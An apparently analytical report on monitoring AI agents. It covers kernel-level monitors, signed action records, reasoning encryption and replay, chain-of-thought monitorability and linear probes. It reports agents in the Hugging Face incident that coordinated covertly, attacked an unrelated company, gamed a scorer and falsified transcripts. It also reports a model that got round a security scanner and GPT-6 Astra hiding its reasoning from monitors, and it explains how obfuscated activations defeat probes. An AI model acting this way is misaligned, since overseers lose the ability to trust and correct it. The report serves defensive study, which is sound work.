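In a separate, simulated test, Li and colleagues switched off one component at a time. The behavioural checks alone caught three of the four attacks, the 75% they report. With a list of known injection patterns added, AEGIS also caught the fourth, the compromised tool. The paper calls these patterns signatures, but they are not cryptographic. AEGIS leaves the list off by default. A policy that only restricted file paths caught none of the four attacks, so the result depended on more specialised checks, including limits on data volume and comparisons between agents.

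Detection rates of 75% and 100% differ by only one attack out of four, and the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks. Even if the four attacks were a random sample, a system that detected only half of all attacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. The evidence on false alarms is similarly thin. AEGIS raised none over 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but if the actions were independent, a system with a 7% false-alarm rate per action would also raise none about one time in 20.

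The overhead looks manageable. At the one-second setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. Programs that did nothing but open or read files ran 24 to 28% slower with recording on, a worst case that few real jobs would approach.

AEGIS can show that the recorded actions stayed within the limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the limits omit something important, an action they fail to cover isn't a violation. The company's payment agent must be allowed to contact the bank, and a payment to the account ending in 907 is a short, encrypted message to an approved address. At the level of system calls, it looks just like a payment to the right account. The company would still need a gateway that reads the arguments to tell the two payments apart.

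AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the recording program and the scheduler are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a university that monitors agents on its own cluster, but the bank would be relying on evidence from machines that the company controls. The bank would need separate attestation of those machines before trusting their reports.

### Unaltered records and complete records

Sokolov proposes an "action evidence package", a signed record of each agent action, including who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The software chains the records together so that later edits can be detected. But as Sokolov points out, all the fields come from the operator's own software. The signature proves that someone with the operator's key produced the record, but it doesn't show whether the software was the approved version at the time.

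Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because another party builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it. To provide a similar safeguard, the proposal has the security chip described earlier include a hash of the action's outcome in the data it signs. In the emulated test, a forged outcome presented with an otherwise valid signature failed the check.

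The verifier then gives separate verdicts on the action (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and the machine (attested, contested or expired). For a payment, "authorised, contested" means that the records show it was authorised but the machine was not running the approved software. Sokolov used a synthetic record constructed to be authorised, so the test covered only the verdicts on the machine.

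Valid signatures and hashes don't prove that the record is complete. Suppose the agent makes four payments, but a fault stops the harness from recording the third. The harness chains the other three records together, and every signature and hash is correct. A record cut off after the second payment also passes verification, because the first two entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. Sokolov reserves the verdict "indeterminate" for incomplete or ambiguous records, but a verifier can't apply it to an incomplete record without some sign that an entry is missing.

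The bank could find the missing payment by comparing the company's record with its own ledger, which shows four payments. This method works for actions that an independent party also records. Comparing records wouldn't reveal that the agent had read a confidential file on the company's own server, unless the server kept a separate log.

The company can also keep the agent from bypassing the recorder. If only the gateway holds the payment credential, and it writes a record before it forwards each request, the agent can't pay anyone without leaving an entry. Attestation could then show the bank that the approved gateway was running. The guarantee would still cover only actions that need the gateway's credentials. A script with direct network access could send a file elsewhere without them.

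### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an evaluation organisation, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. According to the report, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

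Records of single agents contained much of this. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, which show agents discovering the board, posting on it and acting against a company unrelated to their assigned tasks. Reading one such transcript in time could have been enough to stop that agent.

But one transcript could not show how large the operation was or how its parts were connected. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it, sometimes through other agents. The transcript of such an agent contains a peer's request but may not show where the request originated. Some agents also ruined their own chances of completing their tasks in order to gather information for the others. If a log contains only tool names and errors, such a run could look like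 an ordinary failure.

The message board was part of each agent's environment under the definition of state used here, because others could write to it. For the group, it functioned as shared memory. METR notes that a container reset would return an agent to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board, so the board could outlast its members' own memory. An observer with one agent's complete context would have had only the part of the board that the agent had already read, and would have needed the board itself to predict what the group would do next.

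AEGIS addresses this kind of problem by comparing agents, but its alert is triggered when agents write to and read from the same file path. The agents in the incident communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. A record of their connections would have shown each agent using a service it was allowed to use. To detect the board, someone had to examine what the agents were storing in the service and compare it across agents.

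At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained false entries, in which the recorded tool call or its output didn't match what had run. The transcripts showed the preparations for this, and METR found only small tests of the method, though it can't rule out having missed larger falsifications. Signing those transcripts would have protected the false entries along with the true ones. A recorder's signature is useful only if the agent can't tamper with the recorder, so Li and colleagues place theirs in the kernel and assume that the kernel is secure.

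METR's investigators also had far more material than they could read. Over six days at OpenAI, they used about $400,000 worth of model access to analyse it with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. A policy system that had to decide on a request within seconds would face the same difficulties with much less time and money.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

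A series of tool calls can lead to an unacceptable result even when each call is permitted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this problem in a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not covered. In one case it got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused access to the model and added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring, which considers the whole series of actions. OpenAI says monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It also turned the failures into new evaluations before restoring limited access.

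A payment rule can take earlier calls into account by keeping a running total. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any payment above €5,000, and the agent pays €4,900 to the same account three times in one afternoon. A rule that checks each call separately allows all three payments, while a rule with a running total stops the second. AEGIS's limits on data volume are also running totals. Such rules catch only the patterns that someone has thought of, and the agent in OpenAI's example found a route that the approval system's designers had not anticipated. A monitor that judges the purpose of a sequence could catch more, but it would have to infer that purpose from the steps, and honest work can involve the same steps.

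The bank can't easily do this, because it receives only the calls addressed to it. Even linking one agent's calls to each other takes some care, because the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has removed the session identifier that used to connect them. A server can issue its own handle, which the model passes back as an argument. An MCP proposal also documents how to include a trace identifier, but the client supplies that identifier and could start a new one for each payment. Keeping a running total for each credential is safer, provided that the company doesn't give one agent several credentials.

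A monitor also needs to cover the right group of agents. If three of the company's agents each pay €4,900 to the same account, each agent's record shows one permitted payment, and only the total across all three exceeds the limit. In the scanner case, OpenAI could also read the model's comments to the user and its reasoning text, where the model said it was trying to get around the scanner. A log of tool calls alone would have contained the steps but not that explanation.

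## Can the agent's reasoning and internal computation be read?

The agent's reasoning text for a payment request could be as useful to the bank as the model's reasoning text was to OpenAI in the scanner case. It might show that the agent compared the account number with the supplier's record, or that it followed an instruction in the PDF. But with most hosted models, neither the bank nor the company operating the agent can read this text.

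### Summaries and encrypted copies

Most major providers have stopped sending raw reasoning text to customers, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Competitors could use the text to train their own models, and it may contain sensitive or harmful material. Customers get a summary at most. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for a joke produced 148 output tokens, of which 128 (86%) were hidden reasoning. The response included no summary because developers have to ask for one.

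The hidden reasoning can still affect what the agent does next. According to the guide, OpenAI's servers drop the reasoning once the model has answered the user, but the model needs it while waiting for a tool result. Passing the reasoning back to the model improved results on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by about 3%. If the agent looks up a supplier and then requests a payment, the payment may therefore depend on reasoning the company can't see.

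OpenAI can store the reasoning itself, or the harness can carry an encrypted copy:

1. The model writes its reasoning and a tool call.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the harness along with the call.
3. The harness carries out the call and sends the result back with the encrypted block unchanged.
4. The server decrypts the block in memory, uses it to generate the next response and discards the decrypted text.

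OpenAI designed this option for customers whose rules forbid it from keeping their data. If the bank later disputed a payment, an auditor who wanted to read the reasoning would need both the company's copy of the block and OpenAI's key. If the company had deleted the block, nobody could recover the reasoning.

Anthropic returns a "thinking" block with a field called "signature". The cryptographer Matthew Green examined both providers' blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and found no digital signature in Anthropic's field. Both providers appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides the text and lets the server detect any alteration. Green inferred this from how the blocks behave, because no provider had described its method in detail by July 2026. The blocks grow when the model reasons for longer, and changing the encrypted data produces an error.

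A readable summary doesn't have the same protection. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* points out that the summaries sit outside the encrypted part of the block. In Anthropic's blocks, Green could change everything except the protected fields without causing an error. If the company forwarded a summary to the bank, the bank couldn't use the encrypted block to check whether anyone had edited the summary.

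| Item | Model provider | Operator of a hosted model | Resource owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the reasoning | Can read it | Can read it, if the provider supplies one | Can read it only if someone forwards it |
| Encrypted reasoning | Holds the key | Can store and return it | Can't read it |
| Raw reasoning text | Can read it while it exists | Usually can't read it | Can't read it |
| Activations | Can record them while the model runs | Can't record them | Can't record them |

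A company that runs an open-weight model itself can log the model's reasoning and internal computation. Outside evaluators sometimes get temporary access to a closed model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Astra for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

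### Blocks from other conversations

Encryption that detects alterations does not necessarily detect an unaltered block in the wrong place. Green resent old blocks to both providers, and the servers accepted them later in the same session, in different sessions and in different accounts. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks that a different model had produced. Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers.

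Acceptance shows only that the server could decrypt the block. To test whether the text reached the model, Green had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then moved the resulting block to a session on another account. The second session's output included the number, although nothing else in that session had mentioned it. Most replayed blocks, however, had no visible effect.

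A valid block therefore shows that the provider's server created it at some point, but not that it belongs to the current conversation. If a faulty harness attaches the reasoning from last week's approved invoice to today's request, the model might continue as if it had already checked today's account number. Attestation has a similar problem with old evidence, which the verifier solves with a nonce. The server could cryptographically tie each reasoning block to an account, a conversation and the messages before it, so that a block from elsewhere would fail the check.

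At first, OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the replay behavior, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that replayed blocks could be used to recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers could no longer carry out the attack after the providers acknowledged their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI also closed a route for replaying another user's reasoning and strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that these fixes left a gap involving encrypted compaction items, which OpenAI closed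 on 23 October without publicly describing how.

These repairs were meant to keep the reasoning secret. A bank would also need the provider's assurance that each block works only in its own conversation.

### Whether the reasoning states what drove the answer

Even with the raw text, the bank might not learn why the agent chose an account. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

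1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option.
3. They selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether the reasoning in those cases mentioned using the hint.

Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time, figures that NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* also reports. If a planted line in an invoice worked like one of these hints, a monitor that searched the reasoning for a mention of that line would miss most cases.

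But a hint gives the model the answer, so using it takes little reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on harder tasks a model has to write out some of its real reasoning. It can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps while producing one token, so for a longer calculation it must write intermediate results into the text and read them back. On easier tasks, models may write out their reasoning only because training has made them inclined to, and further training could change that.

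Korbak and colleagues therefore consider reasoning text useful but fragile, with "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist". They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use it and to publish the results. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers file such results with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

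The Hugging Face investigation is evidence that the reasoning text is useful. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's part of the work, wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). The agents were working on long, difficult tasks, where Korbak and colleagues would expect the reasoning to be most informative.

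### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. For example, it might read an agent's reasoning and judge whether the agent cheated. OpenAI built 13 evaluations using three designs, with 24 test environments in total.

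- Intervention tests extend the method of Yanda Chen and colleagues. Researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps that the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that software can check, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict whether the behaviour occurred.

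OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and passes 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no honest work. In intervention tests, a model may also change its answer at random. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets, along with a filter that reduces the effect of this noise, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

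In almost every setting in the 2025 tests, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether models changed their answers to please the user.

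OpenAI also tried asking the model questions afterwards, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the reasoning behind it. The bank could ask the payment agent a similar question but would normally receive only the answer.

The tests cover a limited set of behaviours, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. OpenAI also looked at two large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. It found no material loss of monitorability but warned that larger runs might still cause one.

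### GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It had begun to measure controllability, a model's ability to change its reasoning text on request. In a typical test, the model must solve a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning text this way is less likely to be able to disguise it from a monitor.

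GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only 0.3% of these tests when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The accompanying study covered more than 13 models, most of which passed fewer than 10% of the tests. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, wrote that it had noticed the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

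Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did far better. In tests with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a quiz question. Astra still answered the question correctly, but its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, so a monitor reading it would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

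Astra also scored lower in the monitorability tests, in which OpenAI did not tell it to hide anything. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could read:

| Material the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower monitorability at most reasoning lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher monitorability |
| Reasoning and actions together | Lower monitorability at most output lengths |

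Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote longer reasoning. But in a test based on health questions, Astra's reasoning justified answers as if it had reached them independently, when the researchers' intervention had influenced them. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning more openly described it as a way around the rule.

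The better result for actions alone is only partly reassuring. On some tasks, Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. On others, the monitor did better only because Astra hid its violation less skilfully. In one of these, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it can now complete tasks this way that are about ten times as long as before, measured by the time a person would need. This weakens the protection that Korbak and colleagues expected from difficult tasks, because fewer tasks now require the model to write its steps down.

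OpenAI doesn't know exactly why the reasoning has become more controllable. The earlier study found that reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability, but Astra's increased during such training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and it doubts that architectural changes were responsible. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that a later OpenAI study links the decline in transparency to greater ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. The two explanations may be compatible, since controllability and transparency are different measures. In some of that study's tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

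Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, although monitors that could also see its actions caught much more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The quiz answer probably required little reasoning, so it doesn't contradict this finding.

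The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that this newer model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

The less sensitive a monitor is, the less reassuring it is when it raises no alarm. Suppose the company's agent asks to pay an unfamiliar account, and the chance of a planted instruction is 5%. If a monitor that catches 80% of such cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent ones raises no alarm, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the monitor catches only 40%, with the same false alarm rate, no alarm lowers the chance to 3.2%. These rates are illustrative, since the OpenAI tests did not measure payment fraud.

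### Reading activations

A provider can examine the model's activations as well as its text. OpenAI noted in 2025 that larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more of their reasoning in activations instead of writing it out. OpenAI now lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

A common tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at one point in the model:

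*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples without changing the model's own weights. The result *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that some property is present, for example, that an outside instruction has changed the agent's task.

In *Are you still on track!?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used such a probe to detect prompt injection. They recorded the model's activations after it read the user's request and again after it read an outside document, then trained the probe on the differences. The idea is that an ordinary document leaves the model's representation of its task mostly unchanged, while a planted instruction shifts it. Because the check happens before the model writes its output, the provider can stop the agent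 before it acts.

Here is the calculation with three activations instead of the thousands in a real model. The probe has weights of 1, −2 and 2, and *b* is −2.

| Document | Activations before reading it | Activations after reading it | Change | *s* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | −1.3 | 21% |
| Altered invoice | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.4, 1.3 | 0.2, −0.5, 1.2 | 1.6 | 83% |

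With a threshold of 50%, the probe flags only the altered invoice. The calculation takes very little compute. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each such point, so the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs billions for every token.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the probe on kinds of attack absent from its training data, including malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. The probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen altered document higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was close to 1.

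A probe with a high AUC can still make many errors at the threshold a bank would want. Suppose the scores of clean and altered documents follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.99. If the provider sets the threshold so that 1% of clean documents trigger false alarms, the probe will miss about 17% of altered ones.

Whether the probe works also depends on the type of attack. The line "pay this account first" adds a task, which is the kind of change the probe was trained to detect. A false statement that the supplier has changed banks may not change the task, since the agent would still be trying to pay the right supplier, so the probe might miss it.

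### Probes on unfamiliar data

Other probes are meant to detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too unreliable for a robust defence.

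If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven will be correct at these error rates, which is one reason for caution. A deception probe may also miss the altered invoice, because an agent that has accepted a false account number isn't necessarily concealing anything.

Some providers already use probes to detect misuse of their models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers that read the conversation. Checks that use little compute screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to checks that use more. In production, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. This weakness matters for agents because they tend to have long contexts.

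A long context can dilute a probe's signal. Suppose a probe gives each of the 40 tokens in a planted line a score of 12 and every other token a score of −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. In a 400-token invoice containing the line, the average is 0.3 and the probe raises an alarm. In a context of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and it doesn't. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this problem, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. The Gemini researchers found they needed both new probe designs and more varied training data.

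Attackers can also adapt to probes. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that optimised attacks could often reduce a harmfulness probe's detection rate from 100% to zero while still succeeding 90% of the time. Disguising the activations did reduce the model's performance on a more complex task, writing database queries. A probe's results on ordinary test data therefore give little indication of how well it will detect attacks designed to evade it.

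Researchers have also tested whether a model can describe its activations in words. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the best settings, so a provider can't yet replace a probe by asking the model what it is computing.

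All these methods require access to the running model. The company can use them if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but it has to rely on the provider if the model is hosted. The provider could sign a probe's score and send it to the bank with the payment request. The signature would show who reported the score, but the bank couldn't recompute the score without the weights, the probe and the agent's complete context.

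## Why is an agent's state richer and harder to reach than the posture of a device or a user?

A laptop's posture fits into a few dozen fields, such as patch level and disk encryption, and a policy engine can compare each field with a rule. The agent trying to pay the altered invoice may also run on a patched machine with an approved model, but those facts don't show what it has read. The table compares devices, users and agents.

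| | Device | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the record | A few dozen fields | A few fields and a sign-in history | Up to about 3.3 million bits in the context alone |
| Speed of change | Days or weeks, apart from sudden infections | Months for a role, hours for location and sign-in risk | Every step, often within seconds |
| Who holds it | Usually the organisation that manages the device | The organisation's directory | The model provider, the operator and the resource owner each hold a part |
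| Approved values | For most fields | For role and second factor; behaviour has only a usual pattern | For the weights, harness and fixed instructions, but not for what the agent reads |
| Can the subject misreport it? | Malware can, though a security chip limits this | People can lie about their intentions but can't easily fake a second factor | The agent's account of itself is ordinary model output, but software outside the model can record the context and calls |

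### How much a context can hold

In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. A full context of 200,000 tokens can therefore carry up to

200,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3.3 million bits

which is about 415 kB. A posture record of 40 fields with eight possible values each holds at most 120 bits, roughly one part in 28,000. The figure for the context is an upper limit. Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so a real context contains much less information, though still far more than 120 bits.

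An agent's context is harder to check than a laptop's memory, even though it is far smaller. A laptop with 16 GB of memory holds 128 billion bits, nearly 40,000 times as many as the context, but nobody inspects them all. Many belong to copies of files that a software maker has published, and a 256-bit hash can stand for each file. Others, such as those in a half-written letter, rarely affect whether the laptop is safe to admit. A hash also works for an agent's weights, which are very large but have one approved value. It doesn't work for the context, because much of the text is new each time and any part of it might affect the next action.

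If the word "only" drops out of the company's rule "pay only accounts on file", the rule no longer excludes other accounts, although perhaps one token in 200,000 of the context has changed. The effect of "only" depends on the words around it, whereas a policy engine can judge most posture fields separately, since a missing patch is a fault whether or not the disk is encrypted.

### Text without an approved value

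A software maker can publish the correct patch level for every laptop of a given type, but whether a paragraph in an agent's context is harmful depends on the agent's task. The sentence "Please pay future invoices to our new account ending in 907" does no damage if the agent is filing correspondence. If the agent is paying invoices, it could misdirect the money, unless the supplier really has changed banks, in which case the agent should eventually use the new account. For an agent that sorts fraudulent emails for a security team, a context full of planted instructions would be normal.

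The same ambiguity affects permissions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what else is in its context. The permission and the tool the agent calls are the same in both cases.

The nearest human equivalent to an agent's context is a record of behaviour, such as the number of staff records a personnel officer opens in a day. That number has a usual value but no approved one. Comparing against the usual value works when the subject's habits are stable, but a payment agent that reads a different invoice every minute has no usual context, although it may have a usual pattern of sign-ins.

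### Stale checks

An agent's state changes whenever the harness adds a tool result to the context, while a laptop's posture can stay the same for weeks. A check run just before the payment agent opened the PDF would have been accurate at the time but out of date one step later.

Current access systems check much less often than that. Entra, Microsoft's identity management service, issues access tokens, which are digital passes to a particular resource, unrelated to the tokens a model reads. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, Entra re-evaluates its policies when an agent requests a new pass, typically because the old one has expired or a critical event has occurred. If a pass lasts an hour and the agent reads a document every ten seconds, it will read 360 documents after a single check. If one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, the chance that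 at least one of the 360 does is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%.

More frequent checks reduce the detection delay but use more processor time. When Li and colleagues shortened the reporting interval of their AEGIS monitor from one second to a tenth of a second, the typical delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and the verifier used about eleven times as much processor time, though still less than half a percent. But a check is fully current only if its evidence describes the context from which the model produced that particular payment request.

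Security engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". Research on agents has mostly examined the reverse case, in which the agent checks a fact about the outside world and the fact changes before the agent acts on it. For example, the agent might look up a supplier's account number just before a clerk corrects the record, and then pay the old account. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three defences:

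- The harness rewrites the user's prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan a check and a later action that depends on it.
- A monitor looks for risky pairs of tool calls, such as a lookup followed by a payment. A language model labels the pairs beforehand, and the monitor halts the second call and alerts the user.
- The harness replaces a risky pair with one tool that does both jobs, which removes the time between the two calls.

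The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the combined defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate a web browser, where a page can change after the agent chooses a button but before the click arrives, so the same click has a different effect.

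The bank is at risk if the agent has read something new since the last check, or if the account number in the agent's context has gone out of date since the agent looked it up. Fresh evidence about the agent fixes the first problem but doesn't show whether the account number is still current.

### What access products collect today

A company usually owns the laptops it checks, runs management software on them and operates the policy engine, so one organisation holds nearly all the evidence. With a hosted agent, the company has the context, while the provider has the serving configuration and the hidden reasoning. An identity service such as Entra has none of this, only sign-in records.

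Microsoft notes in its Entra documentation that agents usually lack the signals that accompany a person's sign-in, such as a second factor, managed device state or location. The evidence an access policy can use instead depends on how the agent obtains access.

| How the agent obtains access | What the policy can evaluate | What the policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in person | The person's risk, sign-in and location | Allow, limit or refuse access, or ask the person for more proof |
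| With its own identity | A risk level for the agent | Refuse access |
| Through a user account of its own | The agent's risk level, plus device and network state if it runs on a managed machine | Refuse access, or require an approved device |

In the first arrangement, the location is where the person signs in, which may be far from the machine that runs the agent. The policy system therefore checks the person's posture, not the agent's. When an agent has its own identity, the system can only refuse access, because the agent can't respond to a challenge as a person could by confirming the sign-in on a phone. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* adds that an agent running directly in the cloud has no device to check. A rule requiring an approved device would block such an agent with no way to fix the problem.

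Entra derives the agent's risk level from six kinds of event:

- the agent reaches for resources it doesn't normally use;
- it signs in much more often than usual;
- it tries and fails to reach resources it has no permission for;
- it signs in on behalf of a person whom Entra already rates as risky;
- an administrator confirms that someone has compromised it;
- its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft.

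Microsoft lists all six as offline detections, meaning Entra computes them after the sign-in. The altered invoice would not necessarily trigger any of them, because the agent reads its usual mailbox and contacts its usual bank with its usual number of sign-ins. If the harness uses an API key, a fixed secret that gives direct access to a service, the request bypasses Entra's policies.

Even a yes-or-no fact about an agent's configuration can be hard to establish, such as whether the agent requires its users to sign in. The software that enforces sign-in runs on each agent's host, so Microsoft describes it as "not directly observable from the directory". Microsoft instead recommends searching the last 30 days of sign-in records for evidence that users signed in to the agent. If there is none, a person has to inspect the host.

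On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Agent Risk, which will continuously assess agents using signals from identities, data, devices, cloud services, networks and the agents' own activity, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the system should also follow tool calls, consider where data comes from and how sensitive it is, and judge whether an agent's actions still fit the user's intentions.

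These signals reveal much more about the agent's state than a count of sign-ins does. In an example from Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), an expense-handling agent reads a planted instruction and attempts an unrelated task, which Microsoft's system treats as a risk. The altered invoice is a harder case, because a payment agent that pays the wrong account is still making a payment. The announcement describes what Microsoft intends the system to do and doesn't show how often it will succeed.

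### The undecidability argument

Shi and colleagues give a more fundamental reason why no check of an agent can be complete. They call an agent safe if it never generates a sequence of actions that violates a fixed set of permissions, whatever input it receives, and they prove that no method can decide this for every agent. Their proof uses the contrived agent described earlier, which deletes the root directory only if a simulated program halts.

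They extend the argument to checks that consider the current context. An action that looks harmless now may prepare a harmful one later, so a perfect check would have to predict everything the agent does afterwards. A perfect filter for prompt injection would have to determine whether a text changes the agent's intended behaviour. Here they appeal to Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes. They conclude that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

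The proof is sound, but it doesn't distinguish agents from laptops. It would work just as well if an ordinary script that simulates the program and then deletes the directory replaced the contrived agent. Turing's result was about deterministic machines, like the traditional fixed-code software that Shi and colleagues contrast with agents. No virus scanner can be perfect either, but companies still use scanners because they catch many viruses.

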